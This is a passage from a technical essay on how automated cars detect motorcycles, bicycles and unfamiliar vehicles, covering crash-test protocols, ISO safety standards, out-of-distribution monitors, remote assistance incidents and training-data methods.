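Safety organisations test whole cars rather than classifiers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, drives cars towards a car target, a motorcycle target and a real trailer, all stationary. IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) sets speeds of 50, 60 and 70 km/h (31, 37 and 43 mph). The motorcycle faces away from the car, either in the centre of the lane or offset to one side. The driver doesn't brake, and testers run each combination of speed and position three times. A car that slows by less than 39 km/h on average doesn't go on to the faster braking tests for that position.

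The motorcycle tests account for 24 of the 54 possible points, with 18 for braking and 6 for timely warnings. A car that never brakes for the motorcycle can score at most 36 points, which is a "marginal" rating. An "acceptable" rating requires 37 points, and a "good" rating requires 49.

IIHS introduced the harder test because, by the end of 2022, every car was earning the top rating on the old one, which used only a car target at up to 25 mph. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes trials of five car models that had earned that rating. The cars warned the driver in about 9 of 10 trials with the standard car target, but in only about 7 of 10 with the motorcycle targets.

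IIHS also found a difference in a study of more than 160,000 police-reported crashes. Cars from model years 2016 to 2020 with collision warning and automatic braking hit the backs of other passenger vehicles 53% less often than those without, but hit motorcycles only 41% less often. The study measured crashes, so it can't show whether the systems missed motorcycles, mislabelled them or braked too late.

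IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating. The rest most often had trouble with the motorcycle. Every vehicle rated poor hit it when approaching at 31 mph with the motorcycle in the centre of the lane. Every vehicle rated acceptable hit it when approaching at 43 mph, and some were still travelling at more than 25 mph on impact. Like average accuracy, the overall rating can therefore hide a failure to avoid motorcycles at higher speeds.

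Results have improved since then. More than 77% of the 2026 models tested by March had earned at least an acceptable rating, which IIHS now requires for its highest award (IIHS, 2026). *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) lists the Tesla Model Y among the winners, so the car must have braked substantially for the motorcycle target in at least some trials.

That result has little bearing on the two Tesla crashes of July 2022, because IIHS runs this test only in dry daylight, on a straight road, at up to 43 mph. A car can also complete at most 18 braking trials with the motorcycle target. Even if it passes all of them and the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 15%. Manufacturers can buy the same targets and practise on them, so a car may do better on a target than on an unfamiliar motorcycle. A car that labels the target "bicycle"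 but stops in time passes, which is reasonable in a braking test but means the results can't be used to estimate how often cars confuse motorcycles and bicycles.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, has included motorcycles in its braking tests since 2023. In one scenario, which the IIHS test doesn't cover, the car turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle.

Cars that pass a standard test can still fail a slightly different one. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes how AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested automatic emergency braking in four 2026 models. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but the Hyundai Tucson didn't respond in left turns made without a turn signal. Three of the four failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path.

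US law appears to require less than the IIHS test does. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars, but IIHS's *Simple steps could reduce motorcyclist deaths if only we'd take them* pointed out that the proposed rule didn't require the systems to detect motorcyclists. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but there is no sign that regulators added motorcycles. *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2025) stated that automatic braking for bicyclists was neither required nor evaluated in the United States.

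### What the ISO standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for car electronics and software. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Automation affects the driver's ability to control the hazard. In the table Lohn reproduces, a common situation that could kill someone gets level B if drivers can easily control it but level D, the strictest, if they can't.

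A network can label a motorcycle "bicycle" even when every component is working as its designers intended. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of problem. Developers who follow it trace how a situation can expose a weakness in the design and lead to dangerous behaviour. For example, darkness (the triggering condition) might expose a network's poor ability to interpret tail lights (the functional insufficiency). The network might then mistake a nearby motorcycle for a distant car (the output insufficiency), so that its own vehicle brakes too late.

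The standard distinguishes known scenarios from unknown ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring cars on the road to check their estimate of that risk and identify new risks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements for AI components, control of dataset quality, and a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough.

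Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 provides a ready-made pass mark for a motorcycle classifier. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) complained that the two standards, the second of which was then unfinished, don't explain how to evaluate safety measures for neural networks. He proposed using risk–coverage curves for this. With them, an engineer can write a requirement such as "at most 15% risk at 50% coverage" and test whether a network meets it, though someone still has to justify the 15% limit.

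### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

Lohn argued that developers must also measure how well a system performs on out-of-distribution inputs. Most test sets come from the same collection of data as the training set, so a good score mainly shows that the system works on familiar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs helps if the car can hand control to a driver or rely on another sensor. But a car with no steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. It has to decide whether to swerve or carry on even when the object ahead is unfamiliar, so developers need to know how good those decisions are.

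He suggested grading inputs from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution, estimating how often each grade will occur, and setting a maximum failure rate for each. The table uses three grades and invented numbers to show why this matters.

| Input | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 0.9% | 1 in 100 | 90 |
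| Very unfamiliar | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 500 |

Very unfamiliar vehicles appear in only one encounter in a thousand but account for nearly three quarters of the failures. Halving the failure rate on these vehicles would prevent 250 failures per million encounters, while halving it on familiar vehicles would prevent about 50.

Lohn's experiment suggests that such grading is possible for some kinds of change. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkness, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, so he concluded that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. But all of these changes are covariate shift, so the experiment didn't cover novel classes. Blur can be ranked from weak to strong, but it isn't obvious how to decide whether a cargo e-bike is further out of distribution than a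 mobility scooter.

The estimate also requires a frequency for each grade, and developers can't directly count vehicles they have never encountered. The Good–Turing estimate partly solves this problem. It divides the number of vehicle types that appear exactly once in the data by the total number of encounters, which gives the rough chance that the next vehicle will be of a new type. If a fleet has recorded a million encounters and 50 types appear only once, the chance is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. A car that encounters 1,000 vehicles a day would then meet a new type about every three weeks.

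This method estimates how often unknown vehicles will appear, but not how the system will respond to them. To test the response, a developer can hold back some known types from training and test the network on them, but these may be easier or harder to recognise than types nobody has recorded. The estimate also assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic. A fleet that recorded its million encounters before electric scooters became popular would have underestimated how often unknown vehicles would appear.

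## Can a system tell in operation that it does not recognise a vehicle?

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the rest of the system should trust a prediction. To catch unfamiliar objects, most monitors compute a score S(x) for how unusual an input x is and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods, which differ mainly in how they compute the score or train the network behind it. Developers have no examples of the vehicles they want the monitor to catch, so they usually set λ using known vehicles, for example so that 5% of them trigger an alarm.

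### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is 1 minus the highest softmax value, so a network's low confidence triggers the alarm. The energy score uses the logits z directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_k)

The sum covers all classes k. Low logits give high energy, which indicates an unfamiliar object. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged but raises the energy by 5, so energy retains information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards.

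The table applies both scores to the invented network with two classes, bicycle and motorcycle.

| Object | Bicycle logit | Motorcycle logit | Highest softmax value | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of an ordinary bicycle | 7 | 4 | 0.95 | −7.05 |
| Cargo e-bike | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.95 | −5.85 |
| Blurred silhouette of a two-wheeler | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 | −4.19 |
| Mobility scooter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.19 |

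A monitor that raises an alarm when the highest softmax value is below 0.6 flags both the silhouette and the mobility scooter, while one that raises an alarm when the energy is above −3 flags only the scooter. The energy threshold works better here for detecting novelty, because the silhouette belongs to a known class and is just hard to see.

Neither monitor flags the cargo e-bike. An energy threshold of −6 would flag it, but would also flag the silhouette and many ordinary bicycles that are partly hidden.

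### Distances between features

Other scores measure how far an object's features φ(x) lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ_k of each class and takes the smallest result:

M(x) = min over k of √[(φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation before combining them.

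Suppose bicycles average 1 on both a wheels-and-frame feature and a pedals feature, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. The cargo e-bike scores 0.6 and 1, so it is 4 standard deviations from the average bicycle. An ordinary bicycle with its pedals half hidden might score 1 and 0.4. Its raw difference from the average is larger, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, because pedals are often hard to see and their scores vary more. The monitor could therefore flag the e-bike and accept the bicycle, which neither logit score did. But if the training images included many bicycles behind parked cars, the standard deviation for wheels and frame might be 0.3, and the e-bike would be only 1.3 standard deviations from the average.

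An average can also be a poor summary of a class. If the motorcycles in a training set are either small scooters or large touring machines, their average falls between the two groups, where there may be no real motorcycles. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance from φ(x) to the features of the k-th closest training image, with k chosen by the developer. An object between the two groups is then far from all the training images. However, the car has to store features from many training images and search them for every object.

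Neither distance helps if feature collapse has already given the cargo e-bike the same features as an ordinary bicycle.

### Disagreement and sample outliers

An ensemble of M networks provides a score based on disagreement:

S(x) = H(average of the M predictions) − average of the M values of H

H is entropy. This calculation gave 0 bits for the ambiguous image and 0.71 bits for the one on which ten networks disagreed. It needs M times as much computing as a single network, and it misses objects that all the networks mislabel in the same way.

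Developers can also train the network on sample outliers, a method called outlier exposure. They collect images of things outside the known classes and add a second term to the loss:

Loss = average of −ln p_y over known images + w × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k over outliers

Here y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and w is the weight given to the outliers. The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, an outlier given probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 adds a penalty of 2.63 before weighting, compared with 1.10 if each class gets a third. After training, the highest softmax value should be lower for unfamiliar objects. Hein and colleagues tried much the same method with noise as the outliers, and it hardly changed the network's confidence on photographs of new objects, so the choice of outliers matters.

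### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on known and new images. The table gives AUROC in per cent, so guessing would score 50. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
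| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

No method did best on every test. On near-OOD images from ImageNet-200, the energy and nearest-neighbour methods did slightly worse than the much older softmax score. Outlier exposure helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but only a little on ImageNet-200, where it also made far-OOD detection slightly worse. For CIFAR-10, its sample outliers and some of the near-OOD test images both came from ImageNet, though from different categories, which may account for part of the gain.

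The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet results partly from how Zhang and colleagues defined the two groups. They sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they had been for detectors, rather than by content as they did for CIFAR-10.

Newer networks do very well on easy cases but still struggle with lookalikes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from mistakes in ImageNet. They took validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not match to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that annotators could confidently identify as something else. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

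EVA02-L, a strong recent network, had an FPR95 of 1.2% on a set of plants (far-OOD), 16.9% on NINCO (near-OOD) and 65% on the new lookalikes. These figures are optimistic because they use whichever of 21 scores worked best on each set, while a developer has to choose a score before knowing what the new objects will be. But the lookalikes are also harder than most new objects would be, because people had mislabelled them.

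The best of the eight networks trained on ImageNet's labels still accepted 64.4% of the lookalikes. Mahalanobis scores did badly in the 2023 comparison. After a revision that scales every feature vector to the same length, they were the best choice for six of the eight networks, so an old ranking of scores is not much use for choosing one today.

Vision-language models offer another approach, because they can compare an image with any written label. The monitor adds a list of "negative" labels, which name things outside the known classes, and computes:

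s(x) = similarity to known labels / (similarity to known labels + similarity to negative labels)

Each similarity is a sum over all the labels of that kind, and a low s(x) triggers the alarm. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list close relatives of every known class as negative labels, the best model's FPR95 fell from 71.8% to about 51%. When they supplied the true names of the new objects, it fell to 6%. The model's features could therefore distinguish most of the lookalikes, but only with the right labels.

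A developer can add "cargo e-bike" and "mobility scooter" to the list, but can't add a vehicle that nobody has thought of. Researchers are still studying how best to choose the words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 18.2% on images of textures, which are far-OOD, and 60.9% on NINCO.

### What no monitor can learn

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as out-of-distribution only if its inputs fall where known inputs almost never occur, and new vehicles may not meet that definition. Suppose a camera views 30% of cargo e-bikes from an angle that hides the box, and these images are distributed exactly like images of ordinary bicycles. A monitor that accepts 95% of ordinary bicycles will also accept 95% of these e-bikes. Its FPR95, the share of all cargo e-bikes it accepts at that setting, is therefore at least 0.3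 × 0.95, or 28.5%, whatever score it uses.

Even without any overlap, images of known vehicles don't determine which differences matter. Suppose no bicycle in the training set carries a large box. In one city, boxes appear on ordinary delivery bicycles, which the monitor should accept. In another, identical-looking boxes appear on a type of vehicle that the developer wants it to flag. The same training data produces the same monitor, so it will be wrong in one of the cities, even if the developer adds many more images of bicycles without boxes.

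No method can therefore guarantee good results on every kind of new object. A guarantee needs an assumption about how new objects differ from known ones. For example, if the features of every known vehicle are within a distance of 1 from those of some training image, and the features of every new vehicle are more than 1 away from those of all training images, a nearest-neighbour monitor with a threshold of 1 makes no mistakes. Gaps in the training data break the first condition, and feature collapse breaks the second. Outlier exposure relies on a different assumption, that new objects will resemble the outlier samples used in training.

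### Finding the object first

These benchmarks mostly use photographs of a single object, and the monitor only has to accept or reject the whole image. In a street scene, the system first has to find the object. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) explains why detectors often fail to do so. During training, a detector learns to treat everything without a label as background, so it learns to ignore unfamiliar objects. Most novelty scores apply only to boxes the detector has already drawn. If it draws no box around a mobility scooter, there is nothing to score, and the planner receives no warning.

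False alarms are also more likely when a scene contains many objects. If a monitor falsely flags 5% of known objects and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a scene with 20 known objects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In a scene, it is also less clear which unfamiliar objects the monitor should flag, because every street contains objects outside the system's known classes. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark of three-dimensional driving scenes, any object outside the 19 known classes counts as an anomaly if it is on or right beside the surface where vehicles can drive. Bus shelters, benches and other permanent objects away from the road don't count towards the score.

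Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a detector to find unfamiliar objects. They used an image generator to add household items, animals and other unusual objects to street scenes, and a second detector to check the results and draw accurate boxes. They then trained an ordinary detector with "unknown" as an extra class. The table compares it with VOS, an earlier method that creates artificial outliers in the features instead of in the image, and with a detector trained only on known classes. They counted every box from this last detector as "unknown", whatever its label. The first three columns give the percentage of unusual objects found in each of three test sets.

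| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | False detections, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5 | 60.9 | 28.7 | 10,848 |
| VOS | 2.9 | 39.8 | 17.3 | 3,297 |
| Painted outliers | 85.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 | 4,258 |

With VOS, the detector missed 97% of the unusual objects in RoadObstacle, although it detected known classes about as well as it did without VOS. The painted outliers helped a great deal, but mean average precision on known classes fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%. The detector still missed about a third of the unusual objects overall, and two out of three of its "unknown" detections were false.

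The researchers also warn that outlier exposure works less well when the training outliers don't resemble the objects in the test. A detector trained to find penguins and furniture on the road may be no better at recognising that a cargo e-bike isn't a bicycle. This experiment didn't test that.

Scoring every pixel covers even objects that a detector fails to draw a box around. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) gives an FPR95 of 2.1% for the best method listed on RoadAnomaly's 60 images. In this kind of test, FPR95 normally means the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when it catches 95% of the unusual ones.

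That is impressive, but 2.1% of a two-megapixel image is about 42,000 pixels. In the earlier camera example, a rider 25 metres away covered roughly 3,100 pixels, so the falsely flagged area could be as large as 13 riders. The planner also takes objects rather than pixels as input, so further software has to group the flagged pixels into objects.

### Most alarms are false

Unfamiliar objects are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tracked objects are unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of the familiar ones:

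| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms are real, or 4.6%. In general, if π is the share of objects that are unfamiliar, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

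For half the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%. The assumption that one object in a hundred is unfamiliar is also probably too high. If it were one in 10,000, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, about one alarm in 2,100 would be real.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar objects. In the best result on the ImageNet lookalikes, a monitor that falsely flags 5% of familiar objects catches about 49% of unfamiliar ones. In the example above, it would raise about 544 alarms, 9% of them correct, and miss 51 of the 100 unfamiliar objects.

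Developers can also require the monitor to flag an object in several consecutive frames before it raises an alarm. If it had to flag the object in five frames, and its errors in each frame were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 20% to 0.03% and the catch rate from 95% to 77%. In practice, the errors aren't independent. A bicycle half hidden by a parked car will look strange in all five frames, so many of the false alarms will persist.

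### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that these monitors should detect wrong predictions rather than novel inputs, because safety depends on whether the network's prediction is wrong and novelty is only a rough guide to that. They propose judging a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, and call this out-of-model-scope detection.

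A monitor that detects novel images can miss errors and reject correct answers. A clear, well-lit motorcycle that the network labels "bicycle" may have ordinary features, so the monitor should accept the image, and the error goes undetected. An unusually bright photograph may still get the right label. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell by about 13 points but stayed above 80%. A monitor that rejected all of these images as out of distribution would mostly discard correct answers.

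They then tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They simulated one by rejecting every test image they knew to be new. Across 18 tests with new classes, this caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The result was worse for covariate shift and for images altered to fool the network.

The share could be far higher than 7% on a real road, because it depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. Suppose the network mislabels all 100 unfamiliar objects in the base-rate example and 2% (198) of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch 100 of the 298 errors, or 34%, but would miss every familiar motorcycle labelled "bicycle".

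Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on 54 combinations of data and network. The monitors ranked differently for detecting novelty than for detecting errors, so a developer who picks one from a novelty benchmark may not get the one that catches the most mistakes. They suggest fitting the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong, so that the monitor doesn't treat those images as normal. This takes almost no extra effort, and for one simple monitor it raised the share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%.

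The objection is convincing for a monitor that decides whether to trust a single label. For a whole car, however, detecting wrong predictions is also an imperfect goal. Guérin and colleagues count any known label for a novel object as an error, even if the car handles the object safely. For example, a car might label a horse-drawn carriage "truck" and slow down behind it.

Novelty signals are still useful in a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Hodge and colleagues explain that such an argument holds only under the conditions the developers specified, and they want the system to keep checking those conditions on the road and log evidence of any violation. An error monitor can't do all of this because nobody labels the vehicles that a car passes. The developer therefore can't see directly whether the system's error rate has risen, but can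 see whether the traffic has started to look different.

A monitor that is too unreliable to act on for a single object may still be good enough to detect a change across many objects. Suppose it normally flags 5% of objects, or about 500 in 10,000. If those alarms are independent, chance will seldom move the count by more than about 45. A count of 800 in a new city would be strong evidence that something had changed, even if most of the alarms were false. Correlated alarms make the count vary more, but a fleet can compensate by recording more traffic. Engineers can then check the flagged images to find out whether the cause is a new kind of vehicle, a dirty camera or the weather.

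### What the car does after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to slow down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens it by 36%, and also gives the system more time to observe the object. But if only one alarm in twenty is real, the car will slow down for nineteen ordinary objects for every unfamiliar one, and the traffic behind will have to react each time.

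The system can also treat the object as an unknown obstacle. It ignores the doubtful label, keeps the measured position and speed, and allows for a wider range of movement. If an object might accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared in any direction, its position in two seconds is uncertain by 6 metres either way, and the planner keeps the car out of that whole area. When the object is far from the car's path, this doesn't affect how the car drives, so the approach suits a monitor with many false alarms.

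An "unknown" label makes a car safer only if the planner becomes more cautious when it receives one. Uber's software treated objects it couldn't identify as stationary. Autoware by default doesn't export the velocity of such objects, which could lead to a similar mistake.

The car can also request help from a person. Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants, who view the car's sensor data and answer questions or give advice. This takes time, so it is practical when the car has stopped or can stop safely, but not when a rider is two seconds away.

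Asking for human help also depends on having enough people to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally asks for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

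Such a backlog can grow quickly. If 30 requests arrive each minute and a team can answer only 20, then after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. A monitor with many false alarms makes a backlog more likely, and unfamiliar conditions tend to affect a whole fleet at once. Commenting on the San Francisco jam, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the driverless taxis were blocking one another. It suggested that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it handles each car separately.

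### The school bus in Austin

The person may also give the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus on such a road.

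An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

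The car was right to stop, and its software sent a human assistant a question about whether the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No". The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause or reported what the assistant could see or why they gave that answer. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

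The incident also didn't involve a new type of vehicle, since school buses are common in the United States. The doubt evidently concerned what the bus was doing as well as what it was. A monitor designed to detect only new types of vehicle might not have raised an alarm.

Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which records a recall from the previous month, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by the time Waymo reported it.

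The new software evidently didn't end the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The published accounts don't show how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant.

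A system can guard against wrong answers from assistants by treating each answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car's software puts the probability that a school bus's signals are active at 70%, and assistants answer questions about the signals correctly 95% of the time. If an assistant answers "No", the odds that the signals are active are (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. That is far too high for the car to drive past while children are boarding. The car could ask a second person, or wait until its own cameras showed that the stop arms had folded in.

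## Which changes reduce the errors, and by how much?

Monitors and remote assistants deal with a doubtful label after the network has produced it. Developers can also make wrong labels rarer by changing the training data, the training method, the list of classes or the sensors, or they can design the car so that a wrong label does less harm. Few published comparisons give separate results for motorcycles and bicycles. In those that do, some changes helped a great deal and others hardly at all.

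### Searching a fleet's recordings

If errors come from gaps in the training data, collecting the missing cases should reduce them. A company with many cars on the road can search the cars' recordings for these cases. Andrej Karpathy, whose team trained Tesla's networks, explained this method in a talk transcribed by pharath in *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. When he joined Tesla, the detector drew two boxes around a car with a bicycle on the back, although the planner needed only one.

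The team took a few images of the problem and used a machine-learning search to find similar ones in the fleet. People labelled each result as a single car, and the team retrained the network. The new images filled a gap in the training data, and all were labelled by the same rule. Karpathy said the detector improved but gave no figures.

Tesla calls the general procedure its data engine. Cars send back images when the network seems uncertain or the driver intervenes. Engineers add the failure to a test set, request more examples, label them, retrain the network and repeat the process. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, one search for partly hidden stop signs returned tens of thousands of new examples.

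The weak point is the trigger for sending data back, because a car may send nothing if its network confidently labels a cargo e-bike "bicycle" and the driver has no reason to intervene.

In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) ran a controlled test of searching *nuScenes* for training scenes with particular kinds of object. A detector cropped objects from more than 40,000 images, and software picked out about 10,000 crops with unusual features. A vision-language model captioned these, and about 1,000 captions matched target classes such as bicycle and motorcycle. Tsujimoto then trained a lidar detector on a random tenth of the training data plus scenes with those objects. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent.

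| Training data | Motorcycle | Bicycle | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 24.8 | 4.3 | 39.6 |
| Random 20% | 31.1 | 7.5 | 43.3 |
| Random 10% plus 10% with unusual objects | 31.2 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Random 10% plus 10% chosen for two-wheelers | 34.6 | 11.2 | 44.7 |
| All the data | 55.3 | 37.4 | 56.3 |

Adding random scenes to the first tenth raised bicycle AP by 3.2 points, and adding the same number of chosen scenes raised it by 6.9. For motorcycles, the gains were 6.3 and 9.8 points. Searching for unusual objects in general helped two-wheelers hardly more than adding random scenes did, so it helps to know which class is weak.

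Tsujimoto stresses that the method reached about 80% of the full-data score with 20% of the data. But a random 20% reached 77%, and on bicycles the chosen data reached only 30% of the full-data score. The method is useful for deciding what to label first, but it doesn't replace labelling the rest. It also slightly lowered AP on buses, from 59.7% to 58.1%. Tsujimoto didn't compare it with other ways of choosing data, such as picking the examples that are hardest for a detector.

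Picking the hardest examples may be a poor way to find rare ones. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) found that filtering hard examples out of a search greatly increased the share of rare objects in the results. A distant, blurred motorcycle is hard to identify but common, so a search for hard examples can return many like it.

### Staging the missing cases

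Developers can also stage driving situations they lack examples of. RideApart's *California Bikers Teach Self-Driving Cars To See Motorcycles* describes a day when six members of a San Francisco motorcycle club rode around a human-driven test car owned by Aurora, a driverless-vehicle company. The riders passed between lanes, merged in front of and behind the car, and rode alongside it in different positions. The driver also practised stopping behind each type of motorcycle.

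This exercise is cheap and captures close passes that ordinary driving may rarely record. But six riders provide only a few vehicles, and a network may learn to recognise only those, much as happened when Alcorn and colleagues retrained one on 30 objects. RideApart gives no error rates from before or after the exercise, so the benefit is unknown.

### Synthetic images

A simulator can produce any number of motorcycles and label them automatically. Lin, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used one in *RareBoost3D* to generate lidar scans with extra people, bicycles, motorcycles, riders and trucks. They added these to real scans and trained a network to label every point. The table gives the percentage intersection over union (IoU) on real scans and includes two earlier methods.

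| Training data | Bicycle | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans only | 2.6 | 43.7 |
| Real scans plus RareBoost3D | 11.4 | 56.0 |
| Real scans plus SynLiDAR, an earlier synthetic dataset | 33.0 | 62.8 |
| PointAug, an augmentation method | 29.2 | 70.0 |

The new data helped, but both older methods did much better on two-wheelers. Lin and colleagues took the older results from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. They suspect their simulated bicycles and motorcycles came in too few shapes. Scores on some background classes also fell slightly, perhaps because simulated vegetation and ground are too smooth.

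Vassilev and colleagues warn that synthetic data can even make a system perform worse in real traffic. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, attributes the usual drop in performance to differences in appearance, weather, sensors and backgrounds. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) adds differences in the number, size and classes of objects in a scene. One plausible explanation is that the system learns shortcuts. If most of the motorcycles in a training set are simulated, and simulated surfaces are unusually smooth, the system learns to treat smoothness as evidence for "motorcycle", but real motorcycles lack that smoothness.

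Simulators also contain only what their designers thought of. Karpathy gave the example of a truck carrying a truck that carried another truck, which he hadn't known existed until Tesla's fleet recorded one. He said the company trained on simulated images with some success, but that they were no substitute for real ones.

Editing real photographs avoids some of these problems because the rest of the scene stays real. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They started with 360 training photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and used image generators to add camouflage. They then trained a detector on the original and edited pictures and tested it on real camouflaged vehicles. Mean average precision (mAP) rose by 20.1 points for vehicles covered in foliage and 14.4 points for those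 under netting.

Camouflage designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor was harder to imitate. For this camouflage, the gain was 4.4 points, and only after the team fine-tuned a generator on 14 image pairs. Covering parts of the vehicles with plain black bars helped less than realistic camouflage, so the network was learning more than how to recognize partly hidden vehicles. The same approach might work for motorcycles under snow, but the developer has to know in advance which change to expect.

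Generators can also insert whole road users. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaces common objects in street scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, and reports a 34.75% improvement on rare classes over competing methods. Replacing a car with a cyclist should weaken the link between class and background. It also makes cyclists more common in training than on the road, which is a form of label shift.

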